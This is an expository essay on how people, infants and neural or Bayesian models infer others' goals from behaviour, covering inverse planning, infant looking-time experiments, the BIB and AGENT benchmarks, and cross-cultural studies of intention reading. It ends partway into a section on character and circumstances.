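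One model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to him now. But he prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because their discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, he will change his mind and take the $100. A naive agent does not foresee such reversals, while a sophisticated one does and may take a longer route to avoid a tempting shop.

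This lets an observer learn from a failure. Suppose a naive agent sets out for a café six steps away and gives in at a doughnut shop four steps along the route. Let a doughnut be worth 10 to her, and let k be 1 with delay measured in steps. She set out for the café, so it must be worth more than 14 to her (14/7 = 10/5). She gave in at the shop's door, two steps from the café, so the café must be worth less than 30 (30/3 = 10). She therefore values the café more than the doughnut, but less than three times as much. An observer who ignored temptation would probably conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

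The same reasoning applies to repeated choices. Given two visits to the doughnut chain and one to the vegetarian café, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version of the model without temptation favoured the doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise. People were about evenly divided, which is better evidence that they do not simply count choices than that they reason as the model does.

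People also often fail because they don't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that considers a limited number of possible steps, acts on the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out. The agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants a gem behind two doors may spend its only key on the first door and get stuck at the second. A perfect planner would have collected more keys first, so an observer using a standard model, which assumes perfect planning, tends to conclude that the agent wants some other gem. If the observer allows for limited planning, he can see that the agent may still want the gem behind the two doors. This also saves him from having to find a complete plan for every goal in advance.

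In a pilot study with only eight people, the limited-planning model's correlation with average human judgements was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard model. The researchers also tested how accurately the model inferred five people's goals from their moves in the maze and in a word-building game. Three-quarters of the way through, the model's top guess was the person's true goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73 per cent of the time in the word game, which had five. This test did not measure how accurately people infer goals.

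Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, add two more kinds of error, clumsy actions and confused goals. In their word game, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacks "paer", people conclude that it wants "pear". The standard model rates "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach. The model that included every kind of error correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 in the word game (27 people). It was not the best model for every kind of mistake. When the agent had only made clumsy moves, for instance, models that left out poor planning matched people slightly better.

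### Inferring the limitation itself

Some recent studies assume that the goal is known and infer the limitation. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who notice only some of what is on the road. Each driver weighs how useful it is to attend to an object against the effort of keeping one more thing in mind, and is also biased towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. From 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the researchers recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars poorly. Hitting a parked car is so serious that drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on how they drive.

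The researchers also tried to explain a driver's failure to notice ice as a taste for driving on it. They gave the driver a bonus for crossing certain ice patches and looked for the bonus size that best fitted her trips. The resulting driving was noisier than her real driving and favoured one patch, though she had used two about equally. This suggests that behaviour can sometimes distinguish inattention from a simple preference. It does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose argument allows any reward function.

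How much an observer can learn about a limitation also depends on the situation. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated agents who pay to reveal rewards on a branching tree before choosing a path through it. The agents differed in how far ahead they planned and how many rewards they could remember. No single tree was best for every purpose. For example, if a tree is only two steps deep, an observer can't tell agents who plan two steps ahead from those who plan three, because both make the same choices.

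These two studies relied on simulated agents, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) estimates how far ahead real people look in two simulated road tasks. A model whose foresight was limited and varied with the situation imitated their behaviour better than one with unlimited foresight. The estimated depth of foresight also correlated with separate psychometric measures, which is some evidence that it reflects a real trait. But in the highway task, the estimated changes in depth agreed only weakly (0.17 to 0.28) when the researchers retrained the model from a different random start. The researchers treat the estimate as a proxy and propose testing it, for instance by putting people under time pressure.

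### Do people infer the planner?

When people watch someone fail, they might consider many ways the person could be planning and use the evidence to choose between them. Or they might pick whichever explanation fits from a short list of familiar limitations, such as not knowing, giving in to temptation, slipping, and failing to think ahead. The models fit well, but this does not show which of the two people do, because the researchers wrote the list of limitations in every case.

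One reason to favour the short list is that people need to see so little behaviour. In a second set of simulations, which used traffic scenes recorded on real roads, Banerjee and colleagues needed about 12 minutes of driving to estimate three biases, even though they had specified the biases in advance and already knew the driver's goals. People form a view of both someone's goal and her mistake from a single walk across a map. They could hardly do this if they were choosing among all possible planners.

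People may not even identify the limitation. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants, after each of the last two clips, whether the agent had made a mistake. When it had, 81 per cent noticed in the maze and 70 per cent in the word game. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none. But participants correctly identified clumsy actions only 20 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake. Observers may simply allow for occasional mistakes without working out how they happen.

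Observers may also misjudge someone whose plan is cleverer than any they thought of, because most people seem to consider only a few of the plans an agent might have. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, showed 47 adults in Japan an agent collecting parts to build one of several items, with many possible routes to each. The predictions of a full inverse planning model had a correlation of 0.765 with the participants' average judgements, compared with 0.916 for a model in which observers favour plans that are easy to predict. The full model did worse when the agent had more parts left to collect. However, it fitted a few participants better, and the researchers chose tasks on which the two models disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary situations.

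A better test would show people an agent with an unfamiliar limitation, such as a woman who always turns the wrong way after passing a red door. People who learnt to allow for it would be inferring something about how she plans, while people who kept attributing her detours to forgetfulness or a change of mind would be choosing from a short list of familiar explanations. None of the experiments described here tried this, and Alanqary and colleagues leave open which limitations people understand. For now, it seems more likely that people choose from a short list, so they may misjudge anyone whose difficulty is not on it.

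## What do infants assume about other agents?

Adults seem to interpret one another by assuming that people mostly act sensibly to get what they want. They might have learned this from their parents, who spend years telling children what other people want and why they behave oddly. Psychologists can test this by studying babies too young to have understood these explanations. Babies can't say what they think an agent is trying to do, so most of these studies measure how long they look at the agent's actions.

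### How looking-time studies work

Researchers show an infant the same short event repeatedly, ending each trial when she looks away, usually for two seconds. They often continue until her looking time over three trials has fallen to half of what it was over the first three, which is called habituation. They then show her two new events in turn, one that fits the expectation they think she has and one that violates it. If infants on average look longer at the event that violates the expectation, the researchers conclude that it surprised them.

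Infants also look longer at things they have not seen before, so researchers try to make the expected event at least as visually new as the unexpected one. Suppose an infant has watched a ball jump over a wall to reach a cone, and the wall is then removed. The ball no longer needs to jump, so the expected event is that it rolls straight to the cone, which the infant has not seen it do. An infant who responded only to novelty would look longer at the rolling than at the familiar jump.

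*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of how 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months responded to objects and agents. Infants looked about 25 per cent longer (roughly two seconds) at unexpected events than at expected ones. The effect was modest (0.29 standard deviations), but it went in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies. There were some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method. Infants who lost interest faster during habituation looked longer at new sights afterwards, but did not look longer at unexpected events. This is good evidence that longer looking at unexpected events reflects more than a taste for new sights. The analysis is not a fully independent check on the earlier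 work, however, because Shari Liu worked on both the analysis and at least eight of the 33 papers it pooled.

Longer looking at one of two events shows that infants noticed a difference, but not why it mattered to them. Equal looking is harder to interpret, because infants may have no expectation or may not have followed what was happening.

### Reaching for a toy

In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed six- and nine-month-olds a person repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. After the toys were swapped, infants looked longer when the person reached along the familiar path for the other toy than when she reached to a new place for the same toy. They did not respond this way when an inanimate object, rather than a hand, moved towards the toy. Woodward's results suggest that infants expected the person to keep reaching for the same toy.

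But the first reaches fit several goals. The person may want the bear, or she may want to touch that spot on the table. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that she may be avoiding the ball, a possibility that researchers usually ignore. If she wants the bear, she may want that particular one or any toy of its kind. *Will any doll do?* (Spaepen and Spelke, 2007) investigated this question with twelve-month-olds.

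Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things themselves, do not seem to favour any of these explanations. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, showed 20 of them a version of Woodward's events in which the toys changed colour when the person touched them. The infants looked for an average of 22.0 seconds whether she then reached for a new toy or to a new place. Perhaps they did not see her reach as aimed at anything. Or perhaps they thought she might want either the toy or the place, and watching her would not have helped them decide because both goals predict the same reach.

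The researchers then gave other infants better evidence. Some saw the person reach for the same toy in two different places and came to expect her to reach for that toy. Others saw her reach to the same place whichever toy was there and came to expect her to reach to that place. When the person's movements were passive, infants showed no sign of drawing such conclusions. The evidence is small, with 117 infants across five experiments, but it suggests that infants expect a reach to have some goal before they expect the goal to be an object. Infants could learn to expect the goal to be an object by watching people reach, but it is harder to see how they could learn this way that reaches have goals, since they already seem to use that expectation to make sense of what they see.

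### Taking the shortest way

György Gergely and colleagues introduced the disappearing-wall test in 1995 with twelve-month-olds. After seeing an agent jump over a wall to reach its goal, infants looked longer when the agent made the same jump with the wall gone than when it went straight to the goal. Infants who had first seen the agent jump when the wall was not in its way did not look longer at the jump.

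These infants may only have expected agents to travel in straight lines when nothing blocks them. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) therefore tested whether infants could tell a short detour from a long one. Six-month-olds first watched a red ball with a face make high jumps over tall barriers on its way to a blue cone. In the test, the barrier was much lower, and the ball made either a low jump, which was new, or a high jump, which was familiar but higher than necessary. Each experiment had 20 infants.

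| Experiment | Barrier in first phase | Barrier at test | Looking at high jump | Looking at low jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the way | In the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| 2 | Beyond the cone | Beyond the cone | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| 3 | Beyond the cone | In the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

In Experiment 1, infants looked longer at the high jump. They did not simply like high jumps, because the preference disappeared in Experiment 2, where the ball had no reason to jump. But the comparison between the two experiments is fragile, since excluding one unusual infant raised its p-value from 0.042 to 0.081.

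In Experiment 3, infants had only seen the ball leap for no reason. An adult might have concluded that it was bad at getting around. Yet when a barrier blocked the ball's way for the first time, the infants looked longer at the wasteful jump, as if they expected the ball to be efficient. Infants seem to start by assuming that agents plan well, and to suspend that assumption only in situations where it has already failed. Liu and Spelke call this an inductive bias, a tendency to favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.

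### Effort and taste

If infants assume that agents avoid unnecessary effort, they could judge how much an agent wants something by how hard it works to get it. Liu, Tomer Ullman and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 80 infants in three experiments. Ten-month-olds watched an agent take a difficult route to reach one target but refuse a similar effort for another. When the agent could then choose either target, infants looked longer if it chose the one it had been less willing to work for. This result fits the naive utility calculus, in which agents weigh the rewards of an action against its drawbacks.

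Infants might also judge what someone wants by assuming that other people share their tastes. In 1997, Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik had an adult taste crackers and raw broccoli in front of toddlers, showing delight at one and disgust at the other. The adult then held out her hand and asked for some food. Eighteen-month-olds tended to give her whichever food she had enjoyed, even if it was the broccoli, while fourteen-month-olds tended to give her crackers, which they preferred themselves. The younger children may have assumed that everyone likes crackers, or they may have understood her reaction and still thought crackers the right thing to give. Either way, toddlers seem to learn during their second year to act on another person's taste when it differs from their own.

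### Goals without beliefs

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants interpret actions by taking a "teleological stance", which doesn't require attributing thoughts to the agent. On this account, infants assume that an agent acts efficiently to reach its goal in the physical situation. An infant who knows two of the three (the action, the goal and the situation) can therefore work out the third. If a ball jumps over a wall and stops beside a cone, she can infer that the cone is its goal. She can then predict that the ball will roll straight to the cone when the wall is gone. If a screen hides part of the ball's path and she sees the ball jump, she can infer that something is in the way. One-year-olds do seem to infer hidden obstacles like this.

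The situation here is the world as it really is, regardless of how the agent sees it. This works as long as the agent is not mistaken. But if a woman walks past a café because she does not know it is open, an observer who considered only the real situation could not explain her walk by her ignorance, and would have to conclude that she had another destination in mind.

Even Woodward's result does not require infants to attribute a desire. Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, describe a simple rule that would produce it from a record of the agent's choices, without explaining why she makes them. Each time she reaches for the ball when she could have reached for the teddy, the observer raises the probability he assigns to her choosing the ball over the teddy. Once that probability is high enough, he expects her not to reach for the teddy.

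Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, doubt that a system this simple could handle everyday situations, because the same movement can have different goals in different contexts. Someone who reaches for a tap probably wants to turn it on if the water is off, and to turn it off or adjust it if the water is running. They argue that infants are sensitive to such context and to how goals, preferences and beliefs fit together. Butterfill and Apperly accept that infants may have a more flexible way of working out goals, but their rule shows that Woodward's result alone cannot establish which kind of system infants use.

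Looking times measure only which movements an infant expects, so they also cannot show whether infants think that agents like what they pursue. An agent that wants the cone and plans well would move exactly like an anti-rational agent that hates it, and an infant who expects those movements may have either agent in mind, or neither. Repacholi and Gopnik's study is better evidence because the adult showed her feelings. But a toddler who hands over the broccoli is still assuming that a delighted face goes with liking.

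### Do infants learn this from their own actions?

Some psychologists think that infants come to understand other people's goals by pursuing goals themselves. The best-known evidence comes from sticky mittens, which are covered in Velcro so that three-month-olds can pick up soft toys by batting at them. After a few minutes of this, infants respond to Woodward's events much as older infants do, while untrained infants do not. Watching someone else may not be enough, since *Learning from their own actions* (Gerson and Woodward, 2014) compared 30 three-month-olds who acted with 30 who watched and found an effect only in those who acted.

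Older infants also seem to understand actions better when they can perform them. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a 2016 review, reports that six-month-olds who could pinch things between finger and thumb looked longer when a person used the wrong grip for an opening, while those who could not yet pinch showed no expectation. This correlation could arise because some infants are more advanced in general, a problem that training studies avoid. In *Infant action understanding*, Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024) found that teaching nine-month-olds to use a tool improved their understanding of other people's actions, especially among those who had been less skilled to begin with.

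The mittens results are harder to explain than they seem. In *First-Person Action Experience Reveals Sensitivity to Action Efficiency in Prereaching Infants* (Skerry, Carey and Spelke, 2013), three-month-olds who had received mittens training watched a person reach over a barrier for an object. They looked longer when she kept reaching in a curve after the barrier was gone. Their training had included no barriers or detours, so it could hardly have taught them when a detour is wasteful. Yet in other studies, trained infants attributed goals to a person only if she wore the same mittens and touched the same objects. If they had acquired a general idea of what a goal is, they should have applied it more widely.

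Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, suggest that the mittens help by making it clear that touching a toy has an effect. They tested this with 152 three-month-olds who had no training. When a gloved hand reached over a barrier and picked up a ball, infants later showed no reliable preference between direct and curved reaches. When the hand instead made the ball light up by touching it, infants looked at the curved reach for 15.4 seconds and the direct one for 12.4. This preference disappeared if the ball lit up half a second later without being touched, and a repeat of the experiment found the same result.

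These findings also count against the idea that infants simply like to look at curved movements. In a control condition, the barrier had never been in the way, so the curved reaches had been wasteful from the start. Infants in this condition saw the same hand movements but slightly preferred the direct reach.

Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, tried to reconcile the two sets of findings by reanalysing the looking times of 650 infants, most of them about three months old, from eight papers. Infants' expectations depended most on whether an action had a visible effect at the moment of contact and whether it gave clear evidence of its goal. Practice with mittens also mattered, at least for expectations about efficiency. In one statistical model, seeing an effect at the moment of contact raised infants' looking preference for the inefficient reach by 2.2 seconds, and mittens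 training raised it by 1.8 seconds.

This pooled analysis is weaker than one would expect from a sample of 650 infants. All the data on efficiency come from two papers, by Skerry and colleagues and by Liu, Brooks and Spelke, which differed in several ways. For example, the first used mittened hands throughout, while the second used gloved or bare hands. When Liu and Almeida allowed more fully for such differences, the range of plausible values for every factor included zero. They report that the simpler model described the data better overall, but with only two papers it is hard to separate the effect of training from the effects of other differences between them.

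Infants can probably see other people's reaches as aimed at something without first reaching for things themselves. They could still have learned to do this, because a three-month-old has spent many hours watching people pick things up, and has kicked, sucked and turned her head to get what she wants. Liu and Spelke mention a third possibility, that infants start with a rough assumption that agents act for goals and fill in the details from experience. Studies of three-month-olds cannot rule this out.

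### Which findings have held up?

In a well-known set of experiments, infants watched a character try to climb a hill while a second character helped it up and a third pushed it down. Most infants later chose the helper over the one that pushed the climber down. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, repeated the test on a much larger scale and found that infants chose the helper only about half the time.

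This undermines the claim that infants of this age reliably prefer helpers. It is weaker evidence about whether they understood what the climber was trying to do, because an infant could understand that and not care who had helped. A preference for the helper would not have settled the question either, since infants might have liked something else about the helper. Woo and Spelke (2023) wrote in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* that, to their knowledge, no earlier study had clearly shown that infants favour helpers because they understand others' goals. Researchers should therefore stop using the helper studies as evidence of goal attribution, but the studies of reaching and detours never depended on them.

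The evidence that infants track other people's beliefs has also become weaker. Early studies reported that when a person is mistaken about where an object is, toddlers look to the place she will search before she goes there. Several laboratories could not reproduce this. ManyBabies responded by organising a joint study of a simpler question, whether toddlers look ahead differently when an agent knows where something is and when it does not. The failed replications do little to weaken the teleological stance, which does not require infants to attribute beliefs.

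The evidence on goals and efficiency is better, but it comes mostly from small studies that researchers pooled afterwards. The pooled result makes it unlikely that the whole effect is noise, though it does not show whether each finding would replicate in a large study of its own. The results on effort and value also come from far fewer infants than the general finding that infants look longer at unexpected events.

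### What an early start can justify

By six months, and under some conditions by three, infants seem to expect agents to reach their goals without wasted effort. This is long before anyone could explain other people's motives to them, so adults who agree about what someone is trying to do may agree partly because they all began with the same assumption. The infants studied probably came mostly from White families in North America and Western Europe, so the evidence that everyone begins this way is still limited.

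An early assumption can also be wrong. Infants expect unsupported objects to fall, which is usually right, but a helium balloon rises. The assumption that agents take the shortest route fails for a dancer, who moves for the sake of the movement, and for someone who is lost. Observers can discover these exceptions because both behave differently from people going straight to a destination. But an infant who assumed that agents want what they pursue would never see behaviour that contradicted her assumption, even if she were watching an anti-rational agent, which pursues the opposite of what it wants.

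## Can machines learn to attribute goals as infants do?

A three-month-old who expects people to reach for things may have learned this by watching them, but researchers can't test this by raising a baby who never sees anyone reach. They can run a similar test on a machine, because they choose its training data. If a neural network with no built-in idea of a goal learns from enough examples to predict behaviour as people do, experience can be enough to produce those predictions. If only machines with a built-in planner succeed, that is some evidence that learners need something built in. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), which proposes reasoning tests for language models trained on the kind of language children hear, makes a similar case for these "controlled-rearing" experiments.

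### An infant experiment for machines

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns well-known infant experiments into a test for machines. Its videos show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. One shape is the agent, and the others are objects it might want, walls in its way, or a key that removes a barrier.

The preference task is modelled on Woodward's study of reaching. In eight familiarisation videos, the agent goes to the same object each time, say a blue one rather than a red one, and the blue object is always in roughly the same part of the grid. The two objects then swap places. The agent takes a new path to the blue object in the expected ending, and its old path to the red one in the unexpected ending.

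The researchers measure how badly a network predicts the ending, instead of how long it looks, as they would with an infant. As the video plays, the network predicts the next frame or the agent's next move, and its largest error is the measure of surprise. It gets a pair of videos right if this error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

A weakness of this measure is that a network might make its largest error when the agent turns a corner, whatever its goal. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises the same concern about video tests of physical understanding, which usually add up a model's surprise over large parts of a scene.

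Before the test, the networks trained on most of a set of 28,000 background episodes, all with expected endings. The episodes contained the parts of the test but not the combinations. For example, some agents chose consistently between two objects right beside them, and others crossed the grid to reach a single object, but none crossed the grid to choose between two.

### Learning from examples or starting with a planner

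Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks without a built-in planner. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) instead uses inverse planning. Its model assumes that each agent has lasting preferences among objects, plans a route to the one it chooses, and follows that route with varying efficiency. The model learns each agent's preferences and rationality parameter β from the familiarisation videos.

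In the preference task, the model first treats both objects as equally likely goals. After eight clear trips to the blue object, it gives blue a probability of 0.9 for the next trip and red 0.1. If the agent then goes to blue, the probability of blue rises by only 0.1, whereas a trip to red raises the probability of red by 0.9, which the model counts as surprise. It also counts sudden changes in its estimate of β as surprise, along with moves it cannot explain at all.

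The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of system got right. The last column comes from *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), in which 11-month-olds watched videos from the benchmark.

| What the observer should expect | Three networks | Bayesian model | Did infants look reliably longer at the unexpected ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
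| The agent keeps going to the same object | 26.3 to 48.3 | 99.7 | Yes |
| A new agent may not share that preference | 48.2 to 50.3 | 99.2 | No |
| The agent may take the other object if the first is walled off | 74.0 to 81.6 | 99.7 | No |
| The agent takes a shorter path when the walls allow it | 92.8 to 99.2 | 94.9 | Yes |
| An agent that has wasted effort may do so again | 50.1 to 73.8 | 96.6 | No |
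| The agent fetches the key only when it needs it | 67.0 to 79.9 | 98.5 | No |

The networks did about as well as the Bayesian model at predicting efficient paths, so a learner can learn from examples to expect efficient movement. They did badly on preferences. Two of them mostly predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The third scored 26.3 per cent, well below chance, because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place, even though its training data included agents that followed an object from place to place.

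### Beyond the training examples

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a similar benchmark with three-dimensional scenes that include ramps, gaps and doors. It also tests preferences and efficient paths, and adds two kinds of inference. In one, the agent detours behind a screen, which then falls to reveal either an obstacle that explains the detour or no such obstacle. In the other, the agent has overcome a harder obstacle to reach one object than to reach another, and then chooses between them.

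The researchers compared an inverse planning model with a neural network. When the training data included every type of trial, the planning model got 96 per cent of pairs right and the network got 90 per cent. A single adult would get an estimated 91 per cent. When they left the type of trial being tested out of the training data, the planning model still scored 94 per cent, but the network fell to 65 per cent.

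In one type of trial, the surprising ending shows the agent passing straight through a solid wall. A network that had not trained on such trials gave this ending a lower surprise score than the expected one in 95 per cent of pairs. It had probably learned that agents take nearly straight paths, but not that walls stop them.

The network also relied on shortcuts when it had trained on every trial type. When the less preferred object was harder to reach, it scored 100 per cent, because it could predict that the agent would avoid the harder obstacle. When both objects took equal effort and only the agent's past choices could help, it scored 57 or 67 per cent, depending on the trial type. A network can therefore score well overall without using preferences at all.

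### What the infants did

The infants in the study by Stojnić and colleagues watched at home over Zoom, and 47 to 49 completed each task in the main experiment. They looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks, the ones about keeping to the same object and taking an efficient path, so an observer who responded exactly as they did would have failed most of the benchmark.

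Infants may still have the other four expectations. The infants tested had never handled a key like the one in the videos, for instance, and may not have understood what it did. In some tasks the walls moved before the test, so infants may have thought the agent was now somewhere else and might want something different there. But the benchmark's correct answers clearly require expectations that these infants didn't show.

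In the wasteful-agent task, the benchmark marks a model correct if it is less surprised by a wasteful path when the agent has wasted effort before, but the infants gave no clear sign of making that allowance. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously wasteful agent to be efficient in a new setting. That fits Liu and Spelke's finding about the ball that had leapt for no reason, but the new evidence is weak, because the infants did not look reliably longer when the wasteful agent stayed wasteful (p = 0.12). If Stojnić and colleagues are right, a high score on this task makes a model less like an infant, and the Bayesian model scored 96.6 per cent.

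The researchers also trained new versions of the three networks and compared their surprise with the infants' looking times. The average mismatch was between 0.30 and 0.49, where zero would be a perfect match. An imaginary observer equally surprised by every ending had a smaller mismatch of 0.14. This is partly because the infants showed little difference on most tasks, so any network that reacted strongly would match them poorly. The comparison was also unplanned. Still, it is hard to argue that these networks had learned to see agents as infants do.

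### Later networks

Some later networks did much better on preferences without a built-in planner. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions About Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, used a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of a video to relate to one another. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 82.1 per cent on the preference task and 89.8 per cent on the task with the walled-off object. However, Hein and Diepold found that it tended to exploit quirks of the training data.

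*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) reports a network that set new records on three of the benchmark's five main tasks. It learned to link preferences to particular agents, which the three networks from 2021 had failed to do. Those failures were poor evidence that preferences have to be built in, because they showed only that three networks had not learned them from one set of examples.

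Li and colleagues also wrote eight harder tasks involving several agents, covering friendship, mistaken beliefs, and helping and hindering. They trained a transformer to predict the next frame of a video, and it beat the 2021 networks on the older benchmark but fell short on the new tasks. Some of these tasks have weak support in infant research. In one, the correct answer is to expect an agent to approach a helper. Li and colleagues base this on the kind of helper study whose result ManyBabies could not reproduce. Adults would probably still give that answer, so the task may be a better test of whether machines resemble adults than of whether they resemble infants.

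These scores date from 2021 to 2024, so they do not measure how well the video, vision-language and reasoning models of 2026 attribute goals. A newer model could also fail such a test because its visual skills are poor. If it lost track of which shape went where, it would do badly on the preference task even if it could infer preferences correctly. In *BabyVision* (January 2026), a test of basic visual skills, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was still about 20 per cent behind six-year-olds in a pilot study.

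### What each system was given

A fair comparison has to take into account what each system started with.

| System | What it received | What its designers built in |
|---|---|---|
| The three networks of 2021 | Video frames, plus the agent's moves for two of them; about 22,000 training episodes | No planner |
| Bayesian model for the same benchmark | Exact positions of agents and objects; 220 artificial episodes for tuning | A planner, lasting preferences, positive values of β |
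| AGENT's neural network | Exact positions; 1,920 training trials | No planner |
| AGENT's inverse planning model | The same positions and trials | A planner, simulated physics, goals that are always objects |
| A typical language model | Large amounts of human writing | No planner |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the Bayesian model on a small number of episodes, but these included implausible endings, which the benchmark's own training data leaves out. The model also had the advantage of reading object positions from a file, whereas the video network had to work them out from pixels.

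If a model with a built-in planner succeeds, its assumptions are enough to produce the expected answers. This does not show that infants are born with those assumptions, because an infant who had learned them by eleven months would give the same answers.

When a network succeeds by learning, the pattern must have been in its examples. In these benchmarks, programmers put it there by writing agents that keep their preferences and take short routes. A network trained on shapes that wander about would learn to expect wandering. Children watch real people, who behave less regularly, so success on these videos does not show that a child could learn the same thing from daily life. A network can also predict an agent's next move without attributing a goal to it, since it may have learned part of the agent's policy and nothing about what the agent wants.

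Language models raise a different problem, because human writing is full of sentences like "She went back because she had forgotten her keys." A model trained on them can learn from other people's attributions, much as a child might learn from her parents' talk about the neighbours. If it explains a new action correctly, this does not show that watching behaviour would have been enough. A better test would train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with every mention of wants and intentions removed, then compare their answers. Removing every mention would be difficult, because many ordinary verbs, such as "chase" and "hide", imply a goal.

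### Whose answer counts as correct?

In both benchmarks, the correct answer is the one people are supposed to expect. Shu and colleagues checked this by asking 300 adults to rate how surprising the endings were. In every pair they tested, the ending meant to be surprising had the higher average rating. Their inverse planning model's score of 96 per cent therefore means that it agreed with this consensus slightly more often than a single adult did, not that it understood the agents better than people do.

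The programmers know which object they told an agent to prefer, but this doesn't provide an independent standard, because an anti-rational agent programmed to hate the blue object could produce exactly the same videos. The five values of β in the Bayesian model run from 0.2 to 0.8, a range that allows for careless agents but excludes anti-rational ones from the start.

Shu and colleagues give two reasons for testing machines on human assumptions. These assumptions are a useful starting point for learning what an agent values, and a machine working with people has to predict how they will interpret behaviour, even if its own interpretation is good but very different. Matching human interpretations is enough for the second purpose, but they must be the interpretations of the people the machine will work with. The adults who confirmed AGENT's answers were all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk,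 a website where people do small tasks for pay.

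## Do people in different cultures attribute the same intentions?

Many of the people whose judgements match the inverse planning models came from a participant pool at MIT, from elsewhere in the United States or from Amazon Mechanical Turk. People in other cultures may or may not share these participants' assumptions about other people.

Suppose a man picks up someone else's bag from a bench and walks off with it. Observers from two cultures could disagree about whether he was trying to steal it. They could agree that he took it by mistake, but one might blame his carelessness and the other how alike the bags looked. Or they could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a mistake excuses him. Only the first disagreement is about his goal, though all three could easily be described as cultural differences in how people understand intentions.

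### Recognising a goal from movement

Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, tested whether people from very different societies see the same goals in the same movements. They asked pairs of adults in Berlin to act out chasing, courting, following, guarding, fighting or playing, with each person steering an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen. A third person watched and guessed which it was, and all three earned one Deutschmark for each correct guess. The researchers then kept the four clips of each type that people had judged most accurately.

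When 12 other German adults watched these clips and chose among all six types, they were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers gave an easier version to 40 German adults and 23 Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. It used only chasing, fighting, following and playing, and participants chose between the right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The Germans scored 80 per cent and the Shuar 79 per cent, although the Shuar had almost no experience with computers. The two groups also made similar mistakes. When "playing" was the wrong answer offered, the Germans chose it 29 per cent of the time and the Shuar 35 per cent.

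Unlike the maze experiments, this one measures accuracy as well as agreement, because the researchers knew what they had told the players to do. But the players earned money by being easy to read, and the researchers dropped the unclear clips, so the scores probably overstate how well people read ordinary movement. In earlier work, where players followed more detailed instructions and earned nothing for being understood, observers were right only 49 per cent of the time. The German and Shuar samples are also small enough that the researchers could have missed a real gap of five points between the two groups.

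Participants may not have reasoned about goals. The researchers found that simple cues, such as the arrowheads' speed, how often they turned and whether they faced the same way, were enough to sort the clips about as accurately as adults did. Germans and Shuar could therefore agree because both have learnt what a chase looks like, even if they share no assumptions about how people plan.

Both groups also chose from a list that the researchers had written. *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures* reports studies with the Kreung, a people of rural Cambodia, who watched Western point-light displays, which show a moving body as a set of dots. In one study they described what they saw in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and in another they chose from five answers. Across these studies, they recognised anger, fear, happiness, sadness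 and pride more often than chance, but not love. These results concern emotions rather than goals, but they make it less likely that such agreement depends entirely on researchers supplying the answers.

### Character or circumstances

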